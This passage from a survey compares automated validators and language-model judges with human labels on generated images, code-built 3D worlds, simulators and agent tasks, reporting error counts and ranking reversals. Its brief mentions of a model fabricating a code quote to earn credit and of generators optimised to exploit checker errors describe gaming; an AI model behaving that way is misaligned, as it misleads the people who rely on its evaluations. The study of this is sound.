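A ranking does not determine which images pass. Li and colleagues examined individual verdicts in their November 2026 audit, which used 6,240 images from two generators, Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev. Some prompts asked for two to four cell phones, chairs or traffic lights. Others asked for a number of parts on a single object: leaflets on a clover, drawers in a dresser, sockets in a power strip or blades on a turbine. An image passed if a person considered it countable and counted the requested number. The main tests used 2,280 of the images, the first 20 for each combination of generator, prompt wording and number, so that nobody could select convenient cases.

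One of the researchers labelled every image, and two others independently relabelled 600 of them. The third annotator could see the requested number but not the earlier labels, the judges' answers or the generator's name. Pairwise kappa on whether an image was countable ranged from 0.75 to 0.88. Using the consensus of all three annotators where available raised the judges' average kappa only from 0.54 to 0.56, so the choice of annotator had little effect. But all three co-wrote the study and followed the same written rules, so their agreement does not show that other people would accept those rules.

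The judges were five open models: three sizes of Qwen3.5 (February 2026), Gemma 3n (2025) and Gemma 4 (2026). Each ran with and without labelled examples, and with and without permission to reject an image as uncountable, giving 20 combinations. Two combinations, both with examples and permission to reject, show that a correct total can mean little. The error counts follow from the pass rates and agreement that Li and colleagues report.

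| | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from the human pass rate of 79.3% | −2.9 points | −1.1 points |
| False accepts, out of 472 bad images | 252 | 78 |
| False rejects, out of 1,808 good images | 317 | 102 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.277 | 0.764 |

Gemma 4 passed more than half of the bad images and rejected a similar number of good ones. These errors nearly cancelled out, so its total number of passes was almost right, and the two models look about equally good when compared only by pass rate.

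A detector's overall pass rate was even more misleading, because its errors for different objects partly cancelled out. Li and colleagues used 120 labelled images to train and tune a YOLO11s detector for phones, chairs and traffic lights. On 1,080 test images, its pass rate was 4.6 points above the human rate, but it agreed with people on only about 75 per cent of the images, almost exactly what chance would give (kappa = 0.016). Its pass rate was 17.5 points too low for phones, 10.8 too low for chairs and 42.2 too high for traffic lights.

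The traffic lights caused trouble because Li and colleagues required each one to be a single pole with a single signal head. FLUX.2-dev often drew poles with several heads, and the annotators considered only 16 per cent of its traffic-light images countable, compared with 88 per cent for Qwen-Image-2512. The detector could not reject an image as uncountable, so it passed any image that produced the right number of bounding boxes. On the countable images, 98 per cent of its counts were correct.

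These false accepts are errors under the specification, but a customer who asked for three traffic lights might be happy with three poles that have two heads each. The judges' instructions included the rule, yet under some protocols they passed FLUX.2-dev's traffic lights over 70 points more often than people did. The error went the other way for clover leaflets, where Gemma 4's pass rate for Qwen-Image-2512's images was 40 points too low when it had examples and permission to reject.

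The judging protocol also affected the results. Allowing Qwen3.5-27B to reject images raised its kappa from 0.656 to 0.764 when it had examples, but it also rejected some countable images. Examples helped the smallest Qwen model and hurt Gemma 3n. For Qwen3.5-9B, the software that ran the model placed all the example images before the text by default, away from their labels, and kappa fell from 0.69 without examples to 0.33 with them. When each image stayed next to its label, the examples made little difference.

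### Comparing generators

Many people read benchmark scores only to find out which generator is better. Li and colleagues therefore define a measure called comparison distortion, D. If A is the pass rate from the checker and H is the human one, then for generators 1 and 2

D = (A₁ − A₂) − (H₁ − H₂).

When D is zero, the difference between the checker's scores for the generators is correct, even if both scores are too high. Human judges' pass rate was 25.4 points higher for Qwen-Image-2512 than for FLUX.2-dev. With Qwen3.5-27B as the checker, in the protocol with the highest kappa, the difference was 16.3 points, so D was −9.1. With Gemma 4 it was 0.4 points, so D was −25.0 and the generators appeared nearly equal.

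All 20 combinations of judge and protocol made the difference smaller. Imperfect checkers usually shrink differences, but here much of the effect came from traffic lights. Without them, D for Qwen3.5-4B went from −13.6 to −4.2 in its simplest protocol.

Li and colleagues then added a third generator, Z-Image, and used Qwen3.5-4B to judge all three. Two of its four protocols gave these pass rates:

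| Generator | People | Judge counts only, no examples | Judge may reject, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 92.0% | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| Z-Image | 71.3% | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| FLUX.2-dev | 66.6% | 77.1% | 72.0% |

People ranked Z-Image above FLUX.2-dev, but the judge ranked them in the opposite order under all four protocols. Its scores for Z-Image were within 3 points of the human scores, while its scores for FLUX.2-dev were 5 to 11 points too high. Testing the judge only on Z-Image would not have revealed that it overrated FLUX.2-dev.

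The reversal disappears when the traffic lights are left out, as people and the judge then both place FLUX.2-dev above Z-Image. Only one annotator labelled Z-Image's images, and Li and colleagues estimate that the human order could change with a different set of counting tasks. The result shows that a judge can reverse a ranking on a particular benchmark, but not how often this happens. When the researchers compared Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev separately for each object, the judges reversed the human order in 11 of 140 comparisons.

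### From single answers to whole images

Accuracy on single questions can also overstate a judge's reliability. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B on 1,140 countable images generated by Qwen-Image-2512, asking about a range of numbers for each image, such as whether a dresser had exactly four drawers, exactly five or exactly six. The judge answered 97.1 per cent of these questions correctly, but it said "yes" to the right number and "no" to all the others for only 90.4 per cent of the images. It accepted a single wrong number for 5.2 per cent of the images, no number at all for 2.6 per cent and several numbers for 1.8 per cent.

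With 97.1 per cent accuracy per question and about five questions per image, independent errors would have left only 86 per cent of the images fully correct. The actual figure is higher because the errors were concentrated in the same images. The judge made no errors on chairs and traffic lights, but it made at least one on 37 per cent of the dressers and 29 per cent of the clovers. A benchmark would normally ask only about the requested number, so this test is stricter than ordinary use. Still, a developer who relied on the overall accuracy would not have known that the judge was unreliable on drawers.

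Judges also count much less accurately when there are more objects. On 288 ordinary photographs, Gemma 3n and the three Qwen3.5 models gave the exact count 48 per cent of the time for 7 to 10 objects, 25 per cent for 11 to 20, and 11 per cent for 21 to 50. The photographs with more objects may also have been more crowded, so the number of objects may not explain the whole decline. With 7 to 10 objects, 84 per cent of answers were within one of the right number, but a hard constraint requires the exact number.

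Relative position was easier to judge. Li and colleagues tested 390 images whose prompts placed one object relative to another. The Qwen3.5 models agreed with the human label on 95 to 96 per cent of the images, with a kappa of at least 0.87. Gemma 4 agreed on 75 per cent when it answered one question about the whole prompt, and on 91 per cent when it first checked that the objects were visible and then checked their positions.

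### GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7

To see whether stronger models would solve these problems, Li and colleagues gave the clover and traffic light images to GPT-5.5 and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, also from 2026. They gave both models examples and allowed them to reject.

| Pass rate | People | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 clover images | 79.6% | 52.9% | 55.8% |
| 360 traffic-light images | 53.3% | 63.9% | 48.3% |
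| All 600 images | 63.8% | 59.5% | 51.3% |
| Cohen's kappa on all 600 | | 0.522 | 0.432 |

GPT-5.5's overall pass rate was only 4.3 points too low, but again this was because large errors in opposite directions offset each other. It counted the leaflets correctly in 60 per cent of the countable clover images and usually reported too many in the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 was correct in 57 per cent. For traffic lights, Claude's pass rate was closer than GPT-5.5's to the human rate, but it counted correctly in 74 per cent of countable images, compared with 94 per cent for GPT-5.5.

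The researchers chose these two objects because they were difficult, so the figures are weak evidence of how the models would do on chairs. They are still a reason to be cautious about GPT-5.5's audit of GenEval, although GenEval's prompts ask for no more than four ordinary objects. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and these results don't measure what those models can do.

### Where detectors match larger judges

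A detector can still be a useful alternative to a judge, even though the traffic-light detector failed. Li and colleagues trained another YOLO11s detector on the four kinds of parts, and its kappa was 0.862 on 1,143 images. No judge reached that figure in the main tests, though those tests also included the traffic lights. Drawer fronts and sockets have regular shapes that fit neatly into bounding boxes, and few of these images required a decision about whether the object was countable.

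*NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, October 2026) is a broader test of detectors, covering what prompts forbid. Its 4,800 prompts include requirements such as "a non-wooden bench" or "the horse is not behind the computer mouse". An image with no bench contains no wooden bench either, so the checker first confirms that every named object is present. It then uses separate models to detect the objects, trace their outlines, recognise colour and material, and estimate depth. Fixed rules turn the results into verdicts.

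The study compared this checker with eight judges on 600 images. Three people labelled each image, and their majority answers determined the reference label. Each judge answered either one question about the whole prompt or a separate question about each object and statement. In a further test, the separate questions about forbidden properties were worded negatively, such as "Is the bench non-wooden?" instead of "Is the bench wooden?"

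| Cohen's kappa | Whole prompt | Separate questions | Separate, negative wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.482 | 0.743 | 0.665 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.482 | 0.697 | 0.541 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.484 | 0.695 | 0.526 |

The detector-based checker, which needs no questions, had a kappa of 0.720. Only Qwen3-VL-32B did better, and only when asked separate, positively worded questions. The detector-based checker has 1.24 billion parameters and used a tenth of the graphics memory of Qwen3-VL-32B. It made 46 false accepts and 31 false rejects, compared with 32 and 37 for Qwen3-VL-32B.

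Negative wording reduced the kappa of all eight judges, a problem that a rule comparing measurements does not have. If a judge answers "yes" to "Is the bench wooden?", it should answer "no" to "Is the bench non-wooden?" Qwen3-VL-32B reversed its answer for only 77.5 per cent of the forbidden properties, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 40.7 per cent.

This comparison somewhat favours the detectors. Elfatairy and colleagues set the limits in their rules using 140 human-labelled images, which appear to come from the same 600 they used for the test. When they scored each positive statement separately instead of whole images, Qwen3-VL-32B was clearly better, with a kappa of 0.763 against 0.643 for the detectors. For forbidden properties the two were close, at 0.607 and 0.564.

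The rules can also pass an image because a measurement failed. If the depth estimates for the horse and the mouse are too similar to show which is in front, the checker records that the horse is not behind the mouse, and the image passes. Across the full benchmark, 19 per cent of the forbidden relations that passed did so only because the checker could not establish any relation. For depth, the figure was 55.5 per cent. Some of these verdicts are right, since two objects side by side are neither in front of nor behind each other, but the verdict does not distinguish those cases from poor depth estimates.

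EPIC, by Mun and colleagues, also relies mainly on detectors and measurements but takes the opposite policy. Its checks can return "uncertain", which normally blocks the image. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, reviewed 1,000 of these checks. It agreed with 91.7 per cent of EPIC's "satisfied" verdicts, but EPIC had recognised only 61.8 per cent of the requirements that GPT-5.6 Sol considered satisfied. For actions and similar roles, the figure was 36.7 per cent. These results again depend on a model's judgment, but a low figure for actions is plausible because boxes and distances do not show whether one animal is chasing another or standing behind it.

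### Writing in images

A validator can check text in an image more easily than most other image content. A text-recognition program converts the letters into a string, and a rule can then test whether a shop sign reads exactly "OPEN". In their survey of image generators, Wu and colleagues say typography has improved a lot in recent models, but they still list accurate text among the things that need harder tests than the usual metrics.

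The string comparison is exact, but the program can misread the image. If it learned from real writing, it may read a malformed letter as the real letter it most resembles, causing a false accept. Chinese is harder because it has tens of thousands of characters, many of them rare, and some differ by a single stroke. A correctly drawn sign fails if it contains a rare character that is missing from the program's list. The program may also accept a sign with a missing stroke because it still returns the intended character. Running the program on clean printed copies of the required characters would at least show which ones it can read.

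Developers can also give the whole task to a judge. In EPIC, Mun and colleagues use Qwen3-VL-32B to decide whether the visible text is right, and they allow it to answer that it cannot tell. The judge doesn't have to return a character from a fixed list, but the developer loses the exact comparison and again depends on the judge to detect a missing stroke.

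## When a validator and a judge disagree about the same output, which is right?

When a model writes a program instead of drawing a picture, a validator can run the program and read its internal values, while a judge can read the code or look at what appears on the screen. If the two disagree about whether the program meets a requirement, one of them is wrong. To find out which, researchers need a reference label that comes from neither checker, and not every study has had one.

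### Contracts that read a world's state

*WorldCoder-Bench* (2026) is a set of 2,026 tasks in which a language model writes an interactive 3D world as a single web page, using Three.js, a browser library for 3D graphics. In one task, the model must write a basketball game in which the player holds the space bar to build up power, sets the angle with the arrow keys and presses Enter to throw. The prompt lists 14 values that the page must make available to outside programs in a "state object", including the ball's position, the number of shots and the score.

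The validator StateProbe opens the page in a browser and checks that it loads and draws without crashing. It then performs a fixed series of actions, such as key presses and clicks, and copies the state object before and after each one. It compares each change with a contract that experts wrote for the task and that the generator never received. For the basketball game, a contract might require that pressing Enter raises `shots` by one and changes `phase` to "flying". The researchers planted defects in working pages and revised or dropped contracts that did not detect them.

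A page's score is a weighted share of the actions that had the required effect. On the 205 hard tasks in the main test, GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, at 27.8 per cent. Its pages passed 66.2 per cent of the checks for controls and other features, but only 26.3 per cent of the actions on them had the required effect. Many pages evidently had the right buttons but did not respond correctly when they were used.

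The researchers then ran three other evaluators on 1,434 pages generated by seven models. One searched the page's structure for elements such as buttons and labels. Another used GPT-5.4 to judge screenshots. The third was an agent that could inspect the source code and interact with the page for up to eight steps. A "low-scoring" page scored below 30 per cent under its contract.

| Evaluator | Pages passed | Low-scoring pages passed | Rank correlation with the contracts | Relative cost |
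|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of page structure | 32.6% | 33.7% | −0.02 | 1 |
| Screenshots with a visual judge | 2.7% | 3.2% | −0.07 | about 50 |
| Inspecting agent | 49.7% | 45.6% | 0.11 | about 400 |

The correlation is Kendall's tau, which is the share of page pairs that the two checkers rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. If ties are ignored, 0.11 means that the agent and the contracts rank about 56 per cent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

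The agent may pass worlds that look good but do not work. The screenshot judge was much too strict to fit that description, passing only about 39 of the 1,434 pages, and its ranking still had almost nothing to do with the contracts' ranking. The two agreed somewhat more on averages for whole models, where both placed GPT-5.4 first and Gemini 3.1 Pro second. But the judge was itself GPT-5.4, so a preference for its own outputs could explain the first place.

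The comparison also has no independent reference label. The contracts are themselves the reference, so they agree with it perfectly, a result the researchers call definitional. A correlation near zero shows that the evaluators and the contracts disagree, but not which of them is right.

### Wrongly named fields and missing interfaces

There is some reason to suspect that the contracts are at fault. The researchers diagnosed 596 pages on which no action had the required effect. In 42.8 per cent, the main problem was "state schema drift", meaning the state object did not use the field names or data types in the prompt. In another 40.8 per cent, the player's actions did not update the exposed state properly.

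Suppose a basketball game works correctly but stores the score under `points` instead of `score`. StateProbe would fail every action that should change the score, although a player would notice nothing wrong. That verdict is correct under the specification, because the prompt listed the field names. It is also correct under the requirement if the client's software has to read the score. But if the client just wants a working game, the verdict is a false reject, and an agent that passed the page would be right.

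The nine "creative" tasks look particularly doubtful, because all nine models scored zero on every one. The researchers attribute these failures to faulty generative logic, but in their diagnostic table they applied that label to none of the 75 creative outputs and labelled 89 per cent of them as schema drift. The tasks may be very hard, but contracts that demand too much would produce the same pattern, as overly strict tests did on SWE-bench Verified.

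In one experiment, the researchers repaired pages that had left out the state object, which Kimi-K2.5 had done on 21 of the 205 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15. After they supplied the missing interfaces, Kimi's average score across all tasks rose from 18.2 to 20.1 per cent and Claude's from 17.5 to 18.9. If these pages had scored zero before, the repaired ones averaged about 19 per cent for both models, close to the averages for their other pages, which were 20 per cent for Kimi and 19 for Claude. The repaired pages were therefore about as good as the others, and most still failed most of their checks.

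This is good evidence that missing state objects do not explain the low scores. But the experiment did not correct misnamed fields or fields that failed to update, which were much more common problems. GPT-5.4 left out the state object only once, yet 97 per cent of its 71 diagnosed pages had some schema drift. The experiment also covered only two models. A more direct test would have people use a sample of the pages that the agent passed and the contracts failed, without knowing either verdict.

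The contracts can also wrongly pass a page, because StateProbe relies on what the page reports about itself. The basketball prompt requires a fish on top of the backboard and a field called `fishLoaded`, but a page can set this field to true without showing a fish. Only 17 of 410 pages by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every check, and the researchers point out that passing does not establish that the scene looks right.

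### Removing features to settle the disagreement

A reference label can also come from a change the researcher makes on purpose. *WorldBench* (Bakshi, October 2026) gave five leading models the same prompt of about 2,000 words. It asked for a floating island made of blocks, with ten regions such as a desert and a jungle, moving water, changing weather, and four seasons. The generated page did not have to expose a state object. Bakshi argues that nobody could specify requirements such as "autumn looks different from spring" as state variables in advance.

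Two kinds of judge checked each world for 73 required items, such as cacti in the desert. A language model read the code and had to quote the lines that created each item. A program then confirmed that the quotes were in the file. A visual judge looked at pictures of the running world, some taken from a distance and some close up.

| | Pictures show the item | Pictures do not show it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
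| Code found | 184 | 105 | 289 |
| Code not found | 10 | 66 | 76 |
| Total | 194 | 171 | 365 |

The code reader and the visual judge disagreed on 115 of the 365 items, or 32 per cent, and Cohen's kappa calculated from the table is only 0.35. In 105 of these cases, the code seemed to create something that the pictures did not show. The code reader would be right if, for example, a deer was standing outside every camera's view, but the visual judge would be right if the code for the deer never ran.

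Bakshi therefore took the world written by Claude Fable 5.1 and removed five features that both judges had credited. One feature was deleted. For three others, the function that created them stayed in the file but no longer ran, which programmers call dead code. The code for the fifth, a blizzard, stayed in the file behind a condition that was always false. None of the features could now appear, so the right score for each was zero. The combined judge gave half the points for finding a feature's code and half for seeing the feature.

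| Removed feature | Method | Points before | Code only | Pictures only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blizzard | Switched off | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Flowers | Deleted | 1.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cacti | Dead code | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Mangrove roots | Dead code | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Palms | Dead code | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Total | | 7.11 | 5.44 | 1.67 | 3.55 |

The visual judge was right about all three pieces of dead code, and the code reader was wrong about all of them. The code reader quoted real lines, but those lines never run. Combining the judges reduced the undeserved points by a third compared with reading the code alone, but the combined judge still did worse than the visual judge alone because its score is the average of the other two. Averaging also gives an absent cactus half credit, which makes no sense for a hard constraint.

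Two judges can agree and both be wrong. In the blizzard example, the judge that read the code quoted a line that had been disabled, and the visual judge mistook ordinary snowfall near the peaks for a blizzard.

The test does not show that pictures are more reliable overall, because it covered only features that had been removed. It could reveal false accepts but not false rejects, so a judge that reported everything as absent would have scored perfectly. In a separate comparison across all five worlds, the visual judge saw 42 items only in close-up views and 26 only in wide ones. Many of the items it saw only in close-ups were small, such as animals and flowers. A judge with a few fixed views would miss many of these even when they were present, and the code reader would then be right.

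The evidence is also thin, because there were only five removals, all in one world, and the verdicts on 7 of 32 untouched items also changed when the judges ran again. The judges were small Google models, and stronger ones might trace which functions run or recognise a blizzard more reliably.

### Earlier versions that failed

Bakshi also describes simpler checkers that came before the final design. The first looked for keywords in the code. It gave every real world full marks for including all ten regions, but it gave the same score to a one-line file that defined variables with names such as `pine` and `lava` and created nothing.

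The next version of the checker searched the code for 83 patterns to decide whether the world consisted of blocks, and 43 of them matched only one model's file. Renaming variables, which doesn't affect the world a visitor sees, changed scores by up to 14 points out of 38. The checker's rules were exact and would always give the same verdict on the same file, but they described how particular programmers write code, not what the code does. A judge that looked at the rendered world would have been right to ignore the new names.

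One language model invented a plausible line of code for creating palm trees and received credit for it, so Bakshi required every quote to match the source exactly. But this rule also rejected real code that the model had copied with different line breaks or shortened with an ellipsis, and one score fell from 14 to 8. The score recovered to 13 when a model chose line numbers and a program copied the lines.

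Visual judges made mistakes on leading questions and on change over time. One judge was asked whether each of 30 pictures showed the swamp and answered yes every time, even for a picture of the volcano. Another reported falling rain in two worlds. Between successive frames, 38.4 per cent of pixels changed in one world and none changed in the other, so only the first could have had moving rain.

In the world made by Claude Fable 5.1, the visual judge's verdict was that the four seasons looked identical. Bakshi measured how much the balance of red and blue light in the other three seasons differed from spring. The differences were between 0.019 and 0.035, above the limit of 0.015, so the world passed. The colours had changed, but it is less certain that a visitor would notice, because Bakshi chose the limit and did not test it on people. If the client wanted seasons that visitors could tell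 apart, the judge's verdict might be closer to the requirement.

Visual judges can also reject something the client asked for. The prompt required rock fragments floating beneath the island, and the visual judge reported them as misplaced blocks. It had to look for defects without using the list of features meant to float.

### Answers with an independent reference

*Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz et al., November 2026) has a stronger reference. It tests simulators, which are programs that language models wrote to imitate processes such as loan applications. Users can use a simulator to work out what would have happened under different circumstances, for example when an application would have finished if a worker had been away for the morning.

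The researchers collected 9,792 pairs of a program and a question and fixed the correct answer to each before any checker assessed it. The answers came from separate simulators, which the researchers tested against independent implementations, so neither the validators nor the judges were right by definition. Claude models helped write both the simulators and many of the tested programs, so a misunderstanding common to both could have gone unnoticed.

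The usual validator for a simulator is a history check, which runs the program on past inputs and tests whether the results match the records. In one set of records, every loan applicant took exactly one day to fill in a form. One program ignored the recorded durations and always assumed one day, so it matched the records perfectly. But its answer was a day too late when it was asked what would have happened if an applicant had finished in one second.

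Abdul-Muumin and colleagues built another validator, Vouch, which adds tests aimed at the change in the question. For example, it can add an hour to another applicant's duration and check whether the output changes. If the output stays the same, the program is not using the durations. These tests do not require the right answer to the user's question.

Programs written by Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 6,352 answers, of which 277 were wrong. The following counts come from the study's totals and pass rates. The last two checkers both use Claude Haiku 5.5.

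| Checker | False accepts, out of 277 wrong answers | False rejects, out of 6,075 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| History check | 207 | 277 |
| Vouch | 5 | 430 |
| Model answers the question from the documents; the two answers must match | 33 | about 1,400 |
| Model judges the program once for each set of records | 160 | about 1,380 |

The simple validator passed three quarters of the wrong answers. Both uses of the model caught more wrong answers but also rejected more than a fifth of the correct ones, compared with under 5 per cent for the history check. Which is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Vouch accepted the fewest wrong answers and rejected far fewer correct ones than the model did, so the choice of tests mattered more than whether the checker was a program or a judge.

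A judge that saw each individual answer did better. On a sample of 2,028 answers, Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 10 wrong ones and Vouch passed 3. On a sample of 101 answers, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 94 per cent and Vouch passed 84 per cent. Sonnet passed no wrong answers, but the sample contained at most four, too few to show that Sonnet is safer. Haiku had a tool for running the simulator but used it in only 42 per cent of cases and decided the rest by reading.

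Vouch's advantage also depended on the kind of error. Of the 277 wrong answers, 243 came from one system for generating simulators, and 195 concerned changes to the probability that a case takes a particular route. Those probabilities never varied in the records, so the history check could not test them, but Vouch had tests designed for them.

The validators did much worse when the rules of the process changed. The researchers added one worker to a team and ran the old programs on questions about the new situation. The programs answered 93.9 per cent of the questions, and 47.1 per cent of those answers were wrong. Every program failed the history check on every set of records, because none could reproduce all the outcomes under the new rules. Vouch includes this check, so it rejected every answer, including the correct ones. Another method kept only the answers that matched those Claude Haiku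 5.5 worked out from the documents. It kept answers to 47.4 per cent of the questions, and none were wrong. The programs had answered about half of all the questions correctly, so this method kept nearly all the correct answers.

The history check correctly detected that the programs could no longer reproduce the records, but it mistakenly counted each individual answer as wrong for that reason. A validator can apply an accurate test to the whole program and still give the wrong verdict on the part the user needs.

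### Reading a web page and using it

Judges can also disagree with each other because one reads a program and another uses it. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with people on web pages that language models had written. In the main test, experts chose the better of two pages, or declared a tie, for 654 requests. GPT-4.1, the best judge, matched the experts' labels 70.3 per cent of the time, while people matched them 84.6 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1's agreement fell to 60.6 per cent without the code, but only to 69.6 per cent without the screenshots. Each screenshot showed only how the page looked at the start, not what happened when someone pressed a button.

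The researchers also built 502 pass-or-fail tasks, which test hard constraints rather than preferences between two pages. Each task names an action and an expected result, such as clicking a tab called "Market" and seeing a list of cryptocurrencies. People tried every task on the real page and found that 279 worked and 223 did not. Two language models then judged the tasks from the code alone, and UI-TARS-1.5, an agent that controls a computer based on what is on the screen, tried to carry them out. The error counts below are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

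| Judge | False accepts, out of 223 | False rejects, out of 279 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 97 | 28 | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reading the code | 114 | 18 | 73.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, using the page | 42 | 83 | 75.1% |

GPT-4.1 and UI-TARS-1.5 were equally accurate but made opposite errors. The models that read the code often accepted a page because it contained code for the feature, whether or not that code worked. The agent, UI-TARS-1.5, made fewer than half as many false accepts, but it sometimes failed at a task that a person could complete and then marked the page as broken. When the two disagree, the agent's success is therefore fairly good evidence that the page works. Its failure is weaker evidence of a fault, because it may only have clicked in the wrong place.

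These rates may not hold for other kinds of output. In the animation study by Wang and colleagues, where each output had to pass several questions instead of one, most of the code-only judge's errors were false rejects. The web judges date from 2025, and later models may be better at tracing code and using web pages.

In about 8 per cent of the web tasks that did not work, the fault was in the task, not the page. One task's instruction was to scroll through a chat, and its expected result was that the user would be logged out. A judge that marks this task as impossible is correct, but its verdict is not evidence of a defect in the page.

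Judges had trouble recognising when two features served the same purpose. One request required a row for rating a "Demonstration", and the page had an equivalent row labelled "Presentation". A person accepted it, but a language model and an agent both rejected it, even though their instructions said to accept equivalent features with different wording. A validator that searched for the exact word would have made the same error. One of the main reasons to use a judge is that it can interpret intent, but allowing it to do so does not guarantee that it will.

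### When the checkers have the same evidence

Some disagreements disappear when both checkers apply the same criteria to the same evidence. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tests voice agents on simulated phone calls in which they use software tools on a customer's account. A program checked, for example, that the agent had not used any account tool before verifying the caller. A language model that judged the calls against prose requirements agreed with the program on 76 of 88 calls. When the researchers gave a model the program's explicit checks and matching evidence, agreement rose to 85 calls. Two language models each agreed with the program on about 99 per cent of individual checks.

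Much of the original disagreement therefore came from the judging protocol, not from an inability to check the rules. The researchers do not treat the program as the reference, so either the program or the judge could be wrong in the remaining disagreements. High agreement also isn't evidence that both lists included every requirement.

Studies of agents that operate desktop software have used people to decide which checker was right. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced validators that read the state of 33 applications directly, for instance from saved files or a browser's database. These validators agreed with people more closely than a language-model judge did, especially when success depended on details that screenshots did not show. For example, a document may look right on screen even though the agent never saved it.

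Wei and colleagues had already corrected many of the validators' errors, partly with a judge's help. For each application, they ran an agent on about 15 practice tasks and compared the validator's verdicts with a language model's. If the validator was at fault, they had its code or documentation repaired and ran it again on the same final state. Their result therefore favours validators corrected in this way, and may not apply to new ones.

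Automatically generated validators can be much less reliable. In *SCALECUA* (2026), experts reviewed 160 attempts at generated desktop and scientific-software tasks. The executable checks agreed with the experts on 132 attempts (82.5 per cent) and disagreed on 28. The checks ran code on the final state, but the code did not always test what the task required.

A visual judge can do well when the screenshots contain the evidence. *WindowsWorld* (2026) compared the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-Plus with the consensus of two people on 518 intermediate steps, and found a kappa of 0.87. Most errors came from things that were hard to see. The judge passed some steps because the action seemed to succeed, although another window covered the result. It failed others because the agent reached the right state but then quickly minimised or switched windows, so the screenshot no longer showed it. This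 kappa cannot be compared directly with SCALECUA's agreement rate, because the tasks were different.

### Which checker catches which error

The table below covers six types of error and assumes that the validator runs the program and can read its state. Its entries are based on the findings above and on what each checker can observe. The entries on exact measurements and unlisted defects have less direct evidence than the others.

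| Type of error | Example | Validator | Judge reading the code | Judge viewing the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible state | A document looks right but the agent never saved it | Catches it if it reads the saved file | May miss it, because the code does not show what happened when it ran | Misses it unless the screen shows the saved state |
| Exact measurement | A ball keeps 50 per cent of its vertical speed after a bounce instead of 40 | Catches it if the state is accurate | May catch it if the number appears in the code | Usually misses it |
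| Dead code | A function for creating cacti never runs | Catches it if it checks the resulting scene, but a text search misses it | Often misses it | Catches it if the view covers the right place |
| Wrong format | A working game stores the score as `points` instead of `score` | Fails the page, which is right only if the format is part of the requirement | May notice it if the prompt gives the names | Misses it, because the game looks the same |
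| Unlisted defect | The backboard hangs in the air beside its pole, and no rule covers this | Misses it | May notice it from the coordinates | May catch it, but may also report intended features as defects |
| Intent | A required rating row has a different label but serves the same purpose | Wrongly fails it unless someone has listed the alternative | Can accept it, but may apply the wording too literally | Can accept it, but may apply the wording too literally |

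## What happens when a generator is optimised against the checker?

Most of the error rates so far come from checking existing outputs, but developers also use checkers to influence what a generator produces. In search, a system keeps generating outputs until one passes the checker. Training uses the checker's verdict as a reward and adjusts the generator to make rewarded outputs more likely. Either way, the checker's mistakes affect which outputs it assesses next. A checker that ranks existing outputs well can therefore be a poor optimisation target, because the outputs it misjudges may be rare at first but become more common as the generator is optimised.

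Even if a generator isn't trained against the checker, searching for a plan that passes can produce mostly bad results when good plans are rare. The floor plan checker described earlier passes 20 per cent of bad plans and fails 10 per cent of good ones. When 30 per cent of the plans are good, about a third of the plans it passes are bad. If a client's brief is so difficult that only 5 per cent are good, then out of 1,000 plans the checker passes 45 good ones and 190 bad ones. A system that returns the first plan that passes would therefore deliver a bad one 81 per cent of the time.

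### Random errors weaken the signal

In GRPO, a common training method, the generator writes several outputs for the same request. Each output receives a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. Training subtracts the group's average from each reward, then makes outputs that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

Suppose the checker's errors depend only on whether an output is good or bad. The average reward is then the pass rate from before, A = f + (1 − f − r)H, where H is the share of good outputs, f the false accept rate and r the false reject rate. A good output earns 1 − r on average and a bad one earns f. Subtracting A gives

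good output: (1 − r) − A = (1 − f − r)(1 − H)

bad output: f − A = −(1 − f − r)H.

If 30 per cent of the outputs are good, a perfect checker gives good outputs an advantage of 0.70 and bad ones −0.30. With f = 0.20 and r = 0.10, the average advantages become 0.49 and −0.21. Training still pushes in the right direction, but with 70 per cent of the strength. GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which changes the strength again but not the direction.

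Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how this affects a long training run. If 1 − f − r is positive, the share of bad outputs shrinks towards zero. If it is zero, the generator drifts, and if it is negative, bad outputs take over. When it is positive, random errors should therefore change how fast a generator learns but not where it ends up. False rejects matter most near the end of training. Doubling the training time eventually cuts the share of bad outputs to a quarter if there are no false rejects, but only to a half if there are any.

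This result assumes that the generator already produces some good outputs, that nothing holds it close to its original behaviour, and that training continues for long enough, but real training runs stop earlier. Rad and colleagues trained a small language model to write Python programs and added random errors to the test results. As predicted, the model improved when 1 − f − r was positive and got worse when it was negative. But Gupta and Joshi report that when the value was 0.3, the model's final accuracy was 16.0 per cent if most errors were false rejects and 14.6 per cent if most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 per cent without errors.

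### Systematic errors can be learned

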